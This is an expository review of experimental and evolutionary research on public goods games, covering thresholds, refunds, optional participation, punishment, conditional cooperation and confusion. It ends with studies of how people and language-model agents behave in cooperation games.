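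These results also bear on the bystander effect, the finding that a witness to an emergency is less likely to help if other people are present. Kopányi-Peuker describes a 1968 experiment by Darley and Latané in which an assistant pretended to have a seizure. People were less likely to report it when they thought more bystanders were present. But each group contained only one real participant, so the experiment could not show whether a victim in a larger crowd is less likely to get any help.

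### Refunding contributions that fall short

A player may decline to contribute for two reasons. It may fear that too few others will contribute and its money will be wasted, or it may hope that enough others will contribute for it to get the good for free. Refunding contributions when the group misses the threshold removes only the first reason.

With a refund, a contributor pays only if at least k − 1 others contribute. The condition for a mixed equilibrium becomes

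chance of being pivotal = c × chance that at least k − 1 others contribute

With a refund, nobody contributing is still a Nash equilibrium when k is above 1, but a player who departs from it loses nothing. Dufwenberg and Patel therefore say it is no longer a strict equilibrium, one in which every player would lose by changing its choice. The remaining strict equilibria all have exactly k contributors and are efficient. Palfrey and Rosenthal also showed that for every mixed equilibrium without a refund, there is one with a refund in which more players contribute on average.

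How much a refund helps depends on which of the two reasons matters more. It has almost no effect on the four colleagues in the better equilibrium, where each volunteers 69.5% of the time instead of 68.9%. They were already fairly confident of finding two representatives, and the refund doesn't make it less attractive to let others volunteer. The effect is much larger for the 23 players who need six contributors. Nobody contributes without a refund, but a refund creates an equilibrium in which each player contributes about 29% of the time and the group succeeds about 69% of the time.

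Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, compared the two reasons in the laboratory. Some groups had a "money-back guarantee", which returned contributions if the effort failed. Others had a "fair share" rule, which required everyone to contribute if the effort succeeded. In three replications, the guarantee did no better than the standard game, while the fair share rule significantly increased contributions.

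Dawes and colleagues had expected this, because someone who thinks a money-back guarantee will persuade the others to contribute has more reason to free-ride. Under the fair share rule, a player who expects the others to succeed saves nothing by not contributing. Participants' stated expectations gave this explanation some support, but the researchers concluded that motives must also have played a part.

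Together, the two rules would make contributing weakly dominant. A contributor would get its money back if the effort failed, would pay no more than anyone else if it succeeded, and would gain 1 − c by being pivotal. However, the fair share rule requires an authority that can collect from people who did not volunteer to pay, and many groups lack one. Fundraisers without such an authority sometimes promise contributors a bonus on top of the refund if the drive fails.

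### Adding a threshold to a good that doesn't need one

Since a threshold can make contributing worthwhile, a group might set one deliberately. A library charity could refuse to build anything unless donations reach a certain sum. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2009), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, tested this with 210 students in Innsbruck, who played in groups of three. Each student had 20 points and could contribute any whole number of them. Every point contributed returned 0.5 points to each member, but only if the total reached a threshold of 21, 39 or 57. A control condition had no threshold.

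If the others will give 38 points towards a threshold of 57, a self-interested student should give the missing 19 and earn 29.5, rather than give nothing and earn 20. All three would be better off than if nobody contributed. The table gives average payoffs and the share of groups that reached the threshold in games where the experimenters imposed it.

| Threshold | Payoff, no refund | Payoff, half refund | Payoff, full refund | Reached, no refund | Reached, full refund |
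|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 23.9 | 24.6 | – | – |
| 21 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 75% | 82% |
| 39 | 20.3 | 22.0 | 25.0 | 58% | 82% |
| 57 | 7.9 | 18.2 | 25.4 | 17% | 55% |

Without a refund, the highest threshold left students with less than half of the 20 points they could have kept. With a full refund, thresholds did no harm but hardly raised payoffs. One reason is that students contributed an average of 6.4 points or more even in the linear game, which had no threshold. Contributions there always produced something, whereas with a threshold they produced nothing whenever the group fell short.

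Higher thresholds led students to contribute more, but not enough. Without a refund, average contributions rose from 8.3 points at a threshold of 21 to 14.5 at a threshold of 57, which required an average of 19 per student. Students also overestimated one another's contributions. At the highest threshold, they expected a combined average of 32 points from the other two members of their group, who actually gave about 29. Each student made only one decision at each threshold and saw no results until the end, so students could not correct their expectations.

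In other sessions, the students voted on the threshold first. A vote in favour might signal that someone intends to contribute. When a second group member also voted for the threshold, students expected 4.5 more points from the other two and contributed 1.8 more themselves. But payoffs were no higher than when the experimenters imposed the threshold. Without a full refund, students favoured the low threshold of 21, which suggests that they saw the danger in the higher ones.

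In other experiments, success rates ranged from 10% to 82%, according to a review by Croson and Marks (2000) cited by Rauchdobler and colleagues. Groups tended to do better when the good was worth more relative to its cost, when they could communicate, and when refunds were higher. The refund finding conflicts with the experiments by Dawes and colleagues, where the guarantee made no difference. The table above suggests that a refund may do more to protect people from losses than to change how many contribute.

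### When the threshold is uncertain

Organisers often don't know how many contributors they need. For example, residents who want a traffic signal can't tell how many letters will persuade the city to install one. McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, showed that this uncertainty can increase or reduce contributions, depending on what the good is worth.

Suppose each of five players can contribute at a cost of 1. If they know the threshold is three, there is an equilibrium in which exactly three contribute. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to five. Each contribution then raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, whatever the others do. If the good is worth 6 to each player, contributing brings an expected benefit of 1.2 at a cost of 1, so all five contribute. If it is worth 3, the expected benefit is 0.6 and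 nobody contributes. The uncertainty in effect turns the threshold game into the linear game, with a marginal per-capita return of 1.2 or 0.6.

McBride proved a similar result for many kinds of uncertainty. When the possible thresholds are more spread out, a player is more likely to be pivotal if many others contribute, but less likely if the number of contributors is close to the expected threshold. Players with a small chance of being pivotal will contribute only if the good is valuable enough, so uncertainty helps valuable projects and harms marginal ones.

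He then ran an experiment with these numbers at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each of up to 30 rounds, the computer formed new groups of five, and each student chose whether to keep or spend one token. The table compares how many students spent their token from the eighth round on with the symmetric equilibrium.

| Value of the good | Threshold | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
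| 3 | Three | 62% | 53% |
| 3 | One to five | 0% | 46% |
| 6 | Three | 79% | 69% |
| 6 | One to five | 100% | 71% |

Uncertainty changed contributions in the predicted directions, but only by a few percentage points, whereas the theory predicted changes of 62 and 21 points. The difference for the less valuable good comes from a single session and could easily be due to chance.

McBride had also asked the students how many others they expected to contribute, and used their answers to work out how likely each thought they were to be pivotal. Only 65% of their choices maximised their expected payoff given those beliefs. A payoff-maximiser would never contribute when their chance of being pivotal was below the level that made contributing worthwhile, and would always contribute when it was above. The students responded more gradually. The share who contributed rose from under half among those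 who thought their chance was well below that level to about three quarters among those who thought it was far above.

### Settling who contributes

The four colleagues would avoid both shortages and duplication if they could agree on a pair, and talking may be enough to get them there. *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes) reports threshold experiments in which groups that could communicate chose their own contributors. Such an agreement needs no enforcement if everyone believes it and the set is just large enough, because each member is then pivotal and would lose by backing out. In the linear game, anyone who promised to contribute would gain by breaking the promise.

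When people can't talk, relationships between them may still make one set of contributors more likely than another. Dufwenberg and Patel consider players who care about reciprocity as well as their own payoff, so they want to be kind to those who are kind to them and unkind to those who are not. These preferences don't change the equilibria of the basic game. If two of three colleagues volunteer and two are enough, the third can't repay their kindness, because joining would lower the third's own payoff by 0.2 without making either of them better off. The two volunteers also have no reason to think the third unkind for staying out.

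Reciprocity begins to matter if extra volunteers share the cost. Suppose that a lone contributor gets their money back, and that three contributors split the cost of two contributions equally. A third volunteer then reduces what the other two pay. Suppose also that two of the three colleagues are friends who care strongly about returning each other's kindness, and that the third cares only about their own payoff.

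If the third colleague and one friend were the volunteers, the other friend would join them to lighten the friend's load. If all three volunteered, the third colleague would drop out. In the only strict equilibrium, the two friends volunteer. Without cost-sharing, any of the three pairs could form a strict equilibrium, and the colleagues would again have to guess who would volunteer.

Other patterns of friendship can produce several strict equilibria or none. The players must also know how strongly each of them feels about the others, which Dufwenberg and Patel think is more realistic in a small, familiar group such as a work team.

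## Optional games: when players may stay out and forgo the good

In the threshold games, nobody could leave, so a colleague who refused to volunteer still had union representation. Optional games add a third choice, staying out, which gives a player a fixed outside payoff but none of the good. *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2001) illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt. A hunter can join the party and work, join and let the others do the work, or go off alone to catch a hare.

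### How the cycle works

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, consider a large population from which groups of N people are repeatedly drawn at random. Each person decides beforehand whether to contribute, free-ride or stay out. Contributors put in 1 unit each, and the pot is multiplied by a factor r and divided equally among all who take part. Anyone who stays out earns the outside payoff, σ, as does a participant whom nobody joins. People occasionally compare their earnings with someone else's and may copy that person's choice if that person earns more. They don't need to recognise free-riders or meet the same people again.

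With S participants, a contributor gets back r/S from each unit. Suppose that groups have five members, r is 3 and σ is 1.

| Participants | Return on one unit | Gain or loss from contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

If all five take part and contribute, each earns 2. A free-rider among four contributors earns 2.4 while each contributor earns 1.4, so people start to copy free-riders. As free-riders become more common, participants' earnings fall towards zero, and staying out, which earns 1, becomes the better choice. Once most people stay out, the few who still take part are usually in pairs, where a player earns more by contributing than by free-riding. Contributors then become more common, taking part becomes attractive again, and the groups grow until players earn more by free-riding.

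Even in a pair, a contributor earns less than a free-riding partner, 0.5 against 1.5, but the free-rider would have earned 2 by contributing too. Hauert and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Their example has two groups of ten, with r equal to 5. In one group, eight contributors earn 3 each and two free-riders earn 4 each. In the other, two contributors earn nothing and eight free-riders earn 1 each. Free-riders do better in both groups, yet contributors earn 2.4 on average and free-riders 1.6, because most contributors are in the more productive group.

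With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, the payoff formulas of Hauert and colleagues imply that contributing earns more than free-riding when more than about 46% of the population stays out. Taking part earns more than staying out when more than half of the participants contribute. All three choices earn the same when 46% stay out, 27% contribute and 27% free-ride. If people copy others in proportion to how much more they earn, the population circles around this mix without settling. If they instead switch to the choice that is currently best, the population gradually settles at this mix.

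The cycle depends on the payoffs. The outside payoff must be more than people earn when everyone free-rides, which is 0, and less than they earn when everyone contributes, which is r − 1. The factor r must be below N, or a player would gain by contributing even in a full group. It must also be above 2, because the smallest group is a pair, in which a contributor gets back r/2 per token. When r is 2 or less, Hauert and colleagues find only brief bursts of cooperation between long periods in which nearly everyone stays out. The factor of 1.6 in the four-player example from earlier sections is too low, since a token would return only 0.8 even in a pair.

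Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003) tested the cycle with human players and reported the same rock-paper-scissors pattern. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, an online explanation of the model, cites their experiment as confirming the predicted oscillations.

### Why people earn no more than the outside payoff

Cooperation survives, but in the long run the population earns no more on average than if everyone stayed out. In the imitation model, the share of people staying out grows at a rate equal to the outside payoff minus the population's average payoff. Over a full cycle that share returns to its starting value, so its growth rate averages zero. The average payoff over the cycle therefore equals the outside payoff.

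A more valuable good doesn't raise average earnings in the mix where all three choices pay equally. If r rises from 3 to 4 while σ stays at 1, the share who stay out falls from 46% to 20% and the share who free-ride rises from 27% to 53%, but the share who contribute remains at about 27%. Everyone still earns 1 on average, because the extra value attracts free-riders until taking part is no better than staying out.

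Hauert and colleagues conclude that, in the long run, people earn no more than the payoff for staying out, which they could have had without any public good. They still earn more than they would in the compulsory game, where everyone would end up free-riding and earn nothing.

### Why those who stay out must lose the good

The argument would fail if people who stayed out still benefited. Suppose the rules divided the pot among all five people, whether or not they took part. Each unit would return only 0.6 to its contributor, however few people contributed, so contributing would always leave them worse off. People who stayed out would free-ride and also collect the outside payoff. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, therefore exclude clean air and national security from the goods that an option to stay out can help provide. They think the option can help clubs, partnerships and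 workplaces, which can reserve their benefits for members and so, strictly speaking, provide club goods.

A smaller group must also give each contributor a larger return. If a participant's return stayed at 0.6 per unit whatever the group's size, people would still leave when free-riders took over, but contributing would not become worthwhile once they had left. Sasaki (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation*, analyses a version in which each contribution benefits only the other participants, so the contributor gets nothing back even in a pair. Cooperation then appears only in brief bursts, whatever the value of r.

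### Neighbours and repeated meetings

The models so far assume that players meet at random. If people interact only with their neighbours, contributors can form clusters and benefit mostly one another. Szabó and Hauert, in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, simulated players on a square grid, each in a group with the four nearest neighbours. When everyone had to take part, contributors survived only if r was above about 4.5. When players could stay out for a payoff of 1, contributors survived whenever r was above 2. Free-riders invaded the clusters of contributors, players who stayed out replaced the free-riders, and contributors then returned.

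The survival of cooperation could even leave players worse off than if there were no public goods game. In similar simulations by Hauert and colleagues, when r was low, average payoffs fell below the outside payoff.

When the same people play repeatedly, they can also stay out in response to free-riding. In *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022), players can base each choice on how many people contributed, free-rode and stayed out in the previous round. The simulations reached almost full cooperation in conditions where repeated compulsory games and one-shot optional games produced little.

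The most successful strategies contribute as long as everyone else does. After a defection, they free-ride for one round and stay out for one round, in either order, and then return to contributing. Suppose there are three players, r is 1.4 and the outside payoff is 0.1. A player who free-rides on the other two gains 0.53 in that round. If everyone free-rides for a single round afterwards, that player loses only 0.4, the payoff from full cooperation, which is too little to deter the defection. If everyone also stays out for a round, the player loses another 0.3, so the total loss exceeds the gain.

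In a compulsory game, players who remember only the previous round could not punish with two rounds of free-riding and then stop, because both rounds would look the same to them. Staying out lets them tell the first round of punishment from the second. It also gives them some income during the punishment, so a high outside payoff would weaken the threat. In this example, the threat works only if the outside payoff is at most about 0.27.

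### Entry and exit

In experiments, people may use the option to stay out in two ways. They can decline to enter a group, which would raise contributions if cooperative people were more willing to enter than free-riders. They can also leave after seeing what the others have done, which gives potential free-riders a reason to contribute.

Cooperative people might be more willing to enter a game because people tend to expect others to behave as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus bias. Someone who intends to cooperate will then be more optimistic about a partner than someone who intends to defect. Orbell and Dawes (1993) compared one-shot, two-player Prisoner's Dilemmas with and without the option of not playing. Boun My and Chalvignac report in *Voluntary participation and cooperation in a collective-good game* that the option raised the proportion of cooperative interactions.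 In an earlier experiment by Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1984), players chose between cooperation and defection before deciding whether to leave. Cooperators were no more likely to leave than defectors, and often less likely, although the experimenters had expected them to leave more readily.

Nosenzo and Tufano tested entry and exit separately in a game that pairs of University of Nottingham students played once. Each student had 20 tokens. A token was worth 3 points to its owner if kept and 2 points to each player if contributed. Each student earned 60 points if neither contributed and 80 if both contributed everything.

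Some pairs had to play. Others could choose an outside payoff of 61 points, either before deciding what to contribute or after seeing what their partner had contributed. If either partner chose it, both received 61 points. Because so few students chose the 61 points before contributing, the experimenters later repeated that treatment with an outside payoff of 70.

| Treatment | Students who made a contribution decision | Average contribution | Contributed nothing |
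|---|---|---|---|
| No choice | 68 | 22% | 43% |
| Entry, outside payoff 61 | 68 | 22% | 50% |
| Entry, outside payoff 70 | 38 | 22% | 53% |
| Exit, outside payoff 61 | 68 | 47% | 25% |

The option to leave more than doubled contributions, while the option not to enter had no effect. The students did show a false consensus bias, meaning they tended to expect others to act as they did. In a separate game, those who cooperated expected 48% of the others to cooperate, while those who defected expected 31%. But cooperators were no more likely to enter the public goods game. Willingness to take risks was the only characteristic that clearly predicted entry.

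Under the exit rule, students withdrew in 80% of the cases where they had contributed more than their partner and stayed in 90% of the cases where they had contributed the same or less. Nosenzo and Tufano see this mainly as retaliation against free-riders. Leaving was often also more profitable. A student who contributed 10 tokens when the partner contributed none would earn 50 points by staying and 61 by leaving. The exit rule therefore protected contributors from loss, much as a refund does in a threshold game, and we cannot tell from the experiment how much this protection, rather than the threat of exit, raised contributions.

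Self-interest alone would support only very small contributions under this rule. If both partners put in two tokens, each earns 62 points. A player who put in only one would leave the partner with 60, so the partner would withdraw and both would get 61. At three tokens each, the threat of withdrawal no longer works, because a player who cut back to two would earn 64 points and leave the partner with 61, so the partner would gain nothing by withdrawing. The students contributed more than nine tokens on average, so they must have expected partners to react more strongly than this, or had motives besides money.

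Higher contributions did not lead to higher earnings overall. Pairs who stayed together earned an average of 76.4 points each, compared with 64.5 for students who had no choice. But at least one partner withdrew in 76% of the pairs, and including these pairs lowers the average to 64.6. Nosenzo and Tufano caution that this result depends on their choice of outside payoff and on the game being played only once.

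In repeated games, people can respond to one round by staying out of the next, so entry and exit are hard to separate. Boun My and Chalvignac had 135 students in Strasbourg play 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. Each student had 10 tokens per round, and every token contributed paid 0.75 to each participant, however many took part. Some groups had to play, while members of others could stay out of any round and receive 11 or 16 tokens instead. Because this return per token did not rise in smaller groups, the experiment could not produce the cycle that Hauert and colleagues describe.

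Average contributions were 43% in the compulsory groups, 33% with an outside payoff of 11 and 35% with one of 16. Neither difference was statistically significant. But contributions declined more slowly when the outside payoff was 16. Excluding the first and last three rounds, they fell by 4% between the two halves of the game, compared with 14% in the compulsory groups and 18% with an outside payoff of 11.

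In about a third of the groups with the higher outside payoff, some of the more generous members left when contributions fell. Those who remained then either left too or gave more, and the members who had left first came back. This is weak evidence that leaving can work as a threat, since it comes from a few groups and the difference in trends could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Students stayed out in only 3.5% of cases when doing so paid 11 tokens and in 16% when it paid 16, though players who expected nobody to contribute would always have stayed out.

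Averages that count only those who enter can also be misleading. Hauk (2003) found more cooperation among pairs who chose to play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas when they had an attractive outside option. But Boun My and Chalvignac point out that the share of all possible pairs that cooperated may have been no higher than without that option.

### How staying out can help punishers

Groups can also let members pay to fine free-riders. But fining is a kind of public good, because members who contribute without punishing benefit from the fines without paying for them. In a population of free-riders, the first punishers also have many people to fine and little to gain. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) cites earlier models in which compulsory participation favours free-riders, while the option to stay out helps punishers become established.

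Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, explain how punishers can become common when players may stay out. Free-riders never take over permanently, because people who stay out displace them and contributors then return. While everyone contributes, there is nobody to fine, so punishers earn as much as other contributors and their number can grow by chance. Once there are enough punishers, free-riding is no longer profitable. In an example with r = 3, an outside payoff of 0.5, and fines that each cost the punisher 0.3 and the free-rider 1, punishers make up 86% of the population in the long run.

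Rand and Nowak (2011) questioned whether this would work if players could punish contributors as well as free-riders. According to *Voluntary play increases cooperation in the presence of punishment* (Pancotto, Righi and Takács, 2023), models in which players can punish only free-riders lead to high cooperation, but the cycles return when players can punish any choice. In Rand and Nowak's online experiment, people who preferred to stay out contributed little when they had to play, and punished high contributors. Rand and Nowak interpreted this as a defence against being made to take part.

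Pancotto and colleagues looked for the same behaviour among 236 people from several Italian towns. Players in groups of four had 40 tokens each, and whatever they contributed to the pot was doubled. A player who stayed out received 40 tokens. In some games, players could spend 4 tokens to take 12 from someone else, or 8 to take 24.

| Game | Average contribution of those taking part |
|---|---|
| Optional, no punishment | 25.9 |
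| Compulsory, no punishment | 25.3 |
| Optional, with punishment | 26.4 |
| Compulsory, with punishment | 27.6 |

Contributions were highest when people could punish one another and had to take part, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. The average for the optional game with punishment leaves out the 38 people who stayed out. Counting them as contributing nothing would lower that average to about 22 and widen the gap between the optional and compulsory games.

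Those who preferred to stay out contributed less than others when they had to play, 23.9 tokens against 28.3 in the game with punishment. But unlike in Rand and Nowak's experiment, they rarely punished high contributors. Most of the punishment of high contributors came from people who took part and contributed little. High contributors punished people who stayed out about as severely as they punished free-riders.

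This experiment does not test the evolutionary theory directly, because the outside payoff was no higher than what a group of free-riders would earn. A self-interested player therefore had no reason to prefer it, and staying out could not displace free-riding. Everyone also played the games in the same order, ending with the compulsory game with punishment, so experience may explain part of the difference.

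When an institution imposes the fines, members can no longer leave punishment to others. In *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues model an institution that sets a total penalty in proportion to the number of participants and divides it among the free-riders. Suppose five people take part, contributing costs 1, and the penalty is 0.3 per participant. A lone free-rider would be fined the full 1.5, enough to deter free-riding. If all five free-ride, each is fined only 0.3, and nobody gains by starting to contribute.

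When participation is compulsory, a population that starts with too many free-riders stays that way unless the penalty is above 1 per participant. If people can leave, they abandon groups of free-riders, and contributors eventually return. Once everyone contributes, any free-rider would face the full penalty alone, so cooperation lasts. With this option, a penalty just above 0.2 per participant is enough, about a fifth of what the compulsory game requires. The option to leave helps much less when the institution offers rewards, because a lone contributor already collects the whole reward, so a population of free-riders does not get stuck in the same way.

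### When people who stay out still affect the good

All these models assume that people who stay out have no effect on the good. Song and colleagues drop this assumption in their model of punishment. For example, a patient who pays for private treatment makes public hospitals less crowded, while an expert who leaves a knowledge-sharing group takes some knowledge away. In the model, each person who stays out earns the outside payoff and either adds a fixed amount to the good or subtracts a fixed amount from it before the participants divide it.

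With r = 3 and an outside payoff of 1, adding 1 unit to the good for each person who stays out raises the punishers' share from 86% to 88%. Subtracting 1 unit instead reduces it to 13%, and 85% of the population stays out.

At an outside payoff of 0.5, the help from outside has the opposite effect, and free-riders take over completely. Suppose three people in a group of five stay out and the other two free-ride. The three add 3 units to the good, so each free-rider gets 1.5 while those who stay out get 0.5. Free-riders benefit from the people who stay out, so staying out no longer displaces them. When each person who stays out adds this much, punishers prevail only if the outside payoff is above about 0.6.

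## Contributions that self-interest does not explain

A contribution alone does not show whether a player is responding to incentives or has some other reason to give. To find out, experimenters change the game and see whether contributions change. They can remove the reward for contributing, replace the other players with computers that cannot benefit from money, or fix what the others give. If people still contribute when it can only cost them money, either they care about something besides their own payoff or they have misunderstood the game.

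### How much people contribute

In experiments with the linear game, groups usually contribute 40% to 60% of what they could, according to Ledyard's *Public Goods* (1993). *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995) reports that when the game is repeated for ten rounds, contributions typically fall from about half of people's tokens to between 15% and 25%. The same pattern appears when experimenters form new groups every round, so reputation-building alone can't explain the contributions. People who have taken part in such an experiment before still contribute.

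*Why Free Ride?* (Andreoni, 1988) tested whether contributions decline because people gradually learn that free-riding earns them more. When the game was restarted after contributions had fallen, they rose again, which should not have happened if people had learned that contributing loses money. But restarts also raise contributions when people know that the other players are computers, so the recovery doesn't show that they wanted to help anyone.

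### Conditional cooperation

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used the four-player game from the first section, with 20 tokens each and m at 0.4. Forty-four students in Zurich played it once. Each chose a contribution and filled in a table showing how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. One randomly selected student in each group then contributed according to the table, while the other three gave what they had chosen. The selected student could not influence the others, so a self-interested student would enter 0 in all 21 rows.

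Thirteen students, about 30%, did so. Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another six raised their contributions until the others were giving about 10 tokens and then lowered them again. The average contribution outside the table was 6.7 tokens, or a third of each student's tokens. Herrmann and Thöni later found a similar share of conditional cooperators in Russia, though the other types were distributed differently.

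Only four students matched the others exactly. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average, which could explain why contributions fall in repeated games. Suppose four players each give 10 tokens in the first round, and then each gives 80% of the others' average from the previous round. Each player gives 8 tokens in round two, 6.4 in round three and only 1.3 in round ten, so contributions nearly disappear even though none of the four is a free-rider.

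Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested this explanation with 140 students. Each student filled in the table and played ten rounds, in a new group each round, with a reward for correctly guessing what the others would give. Students adjusted their guesses towards what others had given in the previous round, and on average they contributed less than they expected others to give. In simulations based on these patterns, contributions declined even in groups without free-riders.

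### Altruism and warm glow

Altruists care about what other people earn, while people who feel a warm glow enjoy giving itself. In the linear game, neither motive is a reason to match what others give. Each token costs the giver the same amount and earns the others the same amount, however much is already in the pot. Someone with either motive who gives when the others give nothing should therefore give just as much when they give everything. That person's table would show the same positive number in every row. Only one of the 44 students in Zurich filled in the table this way, with one token in each row.

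Altruists should also give more when m is higher, because giving costs them less and helps the others more. Andreoni cites repeated games in which people did so. But *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that a higher return made no significant difference when people made only one decision. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997) tried to separate the motives and found that some people felt a warm glow but that altruism did not explain contributions.

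Conditional cooperators match others' contributions only when contributing raises the group's total earnings. This fits better with following a social norm of doing one's share than with disliking earning more or less than others. People who contribute equal amounts earn the same, so someone who disliked unequal earnings would have a reason to match contributions even when contributing lowered the group's total.

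### Confusion about the game

All of these explanations assume that people understand the game. Contributions cannot be negative, so any mistake by a self-interested player counts as cooperation.

Andreoni's 1995 experiment measured how much cooperation might come from such mistakes. Students played ten rounds in groups of five, with new groups each round. Each student had 60 tokens per round, and m was 0.5. Some received what they earned in the game. Others received an amount that depended only on how their earnings ranked within the group, from $0.95 for the highest to $0.65 for the lowest. The five payments always added up to $4, so contributing could not raise the group's total pay, and it lowered the contributor's own rank. Andreoni therefore attributed any contributions under this rule to confusion. Since hearing about ranks might change how people play, a third set of students saw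 their rank but received what they earned in the game.

| Payment | Contributed in round 1 | Contributed in round 10 | Average over all rounds | Choices to contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary earnings | 56% | 27% | 44% | 28% |
| Ordinary earnings, rank shown | 46% | 9% | 23% | 43% |
| By rank | 33% | 5% | 13% | 75% |

Andreoni estimated that at least 43% of the decisions to contribute in the ordinary game came from kindness and at least a third from confusion. The rest could have come from either. Confusion cleared up quickly. When students were paid by rank, 65% contributed something in the first round but only 7.5% in the last. The share who contributed out of kindness rose at first, then fell back to about where it started. Andreoni suggested that contributions in such games fall partly because people's attempts to be kind are frustrated.

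Later experiments used computers as the other players, so that nobody else could benefit. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found the same types of player as in games between people. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* notes that about half of the participants again counted as conditional cooperators, though they had answered questions meant to check their understanding of the game.

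Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, had 616 people in Lausanne play the same four-player game. They first played one round with computers that chose at random. Although contributing could only lose them money, 82% contributed, and the average contribution was 41% of their tokens. They then played nine rounds in fixed groups of people. After each round, some saw only their own earnings, some saw only the others' contributions, some saw both and some saw neither.

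Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among people who saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% among people who saw only the others' contributions. The decline in the second group was not statistically significantly faster than among people who saw nothing. People who saw the others' contributions could have worked out their own earnings, yet contributions fell faster when they were shown their earnings as well. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that people were mainly learning which choices earned them more. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached the same conclusion from 237 published games.

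Afterwards, only 25% of participants knew that a player's most profitable contribution in a single round does not depend on what the others give. Over half said they had tried to earn as much as possible for themselves, while 28% said they had wanted equal outcomes. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that many people treat the linear game as if it had a threshold, perhaps because threshold situations are more common in daily life. They might then think that matching the others' contributions is in their own interest.

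Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. Their participants had to answer every question about the game correctly before starting. They contributed more when playing with people than with computers, and the mix of types also differed. Wang and colleagues think that people who contributed when playing with computers may have been following a social norm. In a separate experiment, reported in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, telling some participants which choices would maximise their own income and the group's had no significant effect on their contributions.

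Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, object that 74% of participants in one of Wang and colleagues' two studies still gave a wrong answer when asked whether the best contribution in a round depends on what the others contribute. Some may have thought that their own choice could influence the others within the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with simpler instructions, and that the participants still gave substantial amounts to computers.

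Confusion seems to explain a good part of what people contribute, especially in early rounds, since so many contribute even when nobody can benefit. It probably doesn't explain everything, because students in Andreoni's experiment gave much less when the group could not gain, and those in Wang's gave more to people than to computers.

### When others might consult AI

If people match what they expect from others, anything that lowers their expectations should lower their contributions. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, tested people who could not use AI but knew whether others in their group were allowed to. These participants contributed less to a public good when the others were allowed to use AI. They also made less effort in a weakest-link game, where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group.

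The share of conditional cooperators hardly changed. But people felt more distant from group members who might use AI, expected others to contribute less, and considered lower contributions appropriate. This suggests that they were still willing to match others' contributions but expected those contributions to be lower. In the weakest-link game, even a self-interested player who expected less effort from others would make less effort, because any effort above the lowest in the group is wasted.

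### AI agents in a game with nothing at stake

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on AI agents in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using five language models in 3,950 games. Each model came from a different company and was of a kind that someone might use to run many agents at once. The game was a collective-risk dilemma, which other researchers designed in 2008 to study climate change.

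Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool and then sees what everyone else put in. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses everything with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round.

This is a threshold game, and as long as p is below 1 it has two kinds of equilibrium. Nobody contributing is always an equilibrium, because one player can't raise 120 units alone. The other kind requires the pool to hold exactly 120, since otherwise someone could give less without missing the target. A player who has given x then keeps 40 − x. If that player gave nothing instead, the group would miss the target and the player would expect 40 × (1 − p). Giving x is therefore worthwhile only if

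40 − x ≥ 40 × (1 − p), or x ≤ 40p

The six players must give 20 on average, so all of them can satisfy this condition only if p is at least 0.5. Giving 20 leaves a player with 20 units, instead of an expected 4 if the risk is 90% or 36 if it is 10%. The group also does best to contribute nothing when p is below 0.5 and exactly 120 when p is above 0.5.

Six copies of the same model played together at eleven levels of risk, from 0% to 100%. GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave an average of 18 to 22 units at every risk level above zero, whether or not the target was worth reaching. Grok 4.20 gave between 29 and 40. In the original experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

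Risk aversion could explain why a model contributes when the risk is only 10%, since a very cautious player might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. But when the risk is zero, players keep their remaining units even if the group misses the target. Contributing then costs the player money and helps nobody, so neither self-interest nor altruism is a reason to do it. Four of the five models, all except GPT-5.6 Luna, still contributed.

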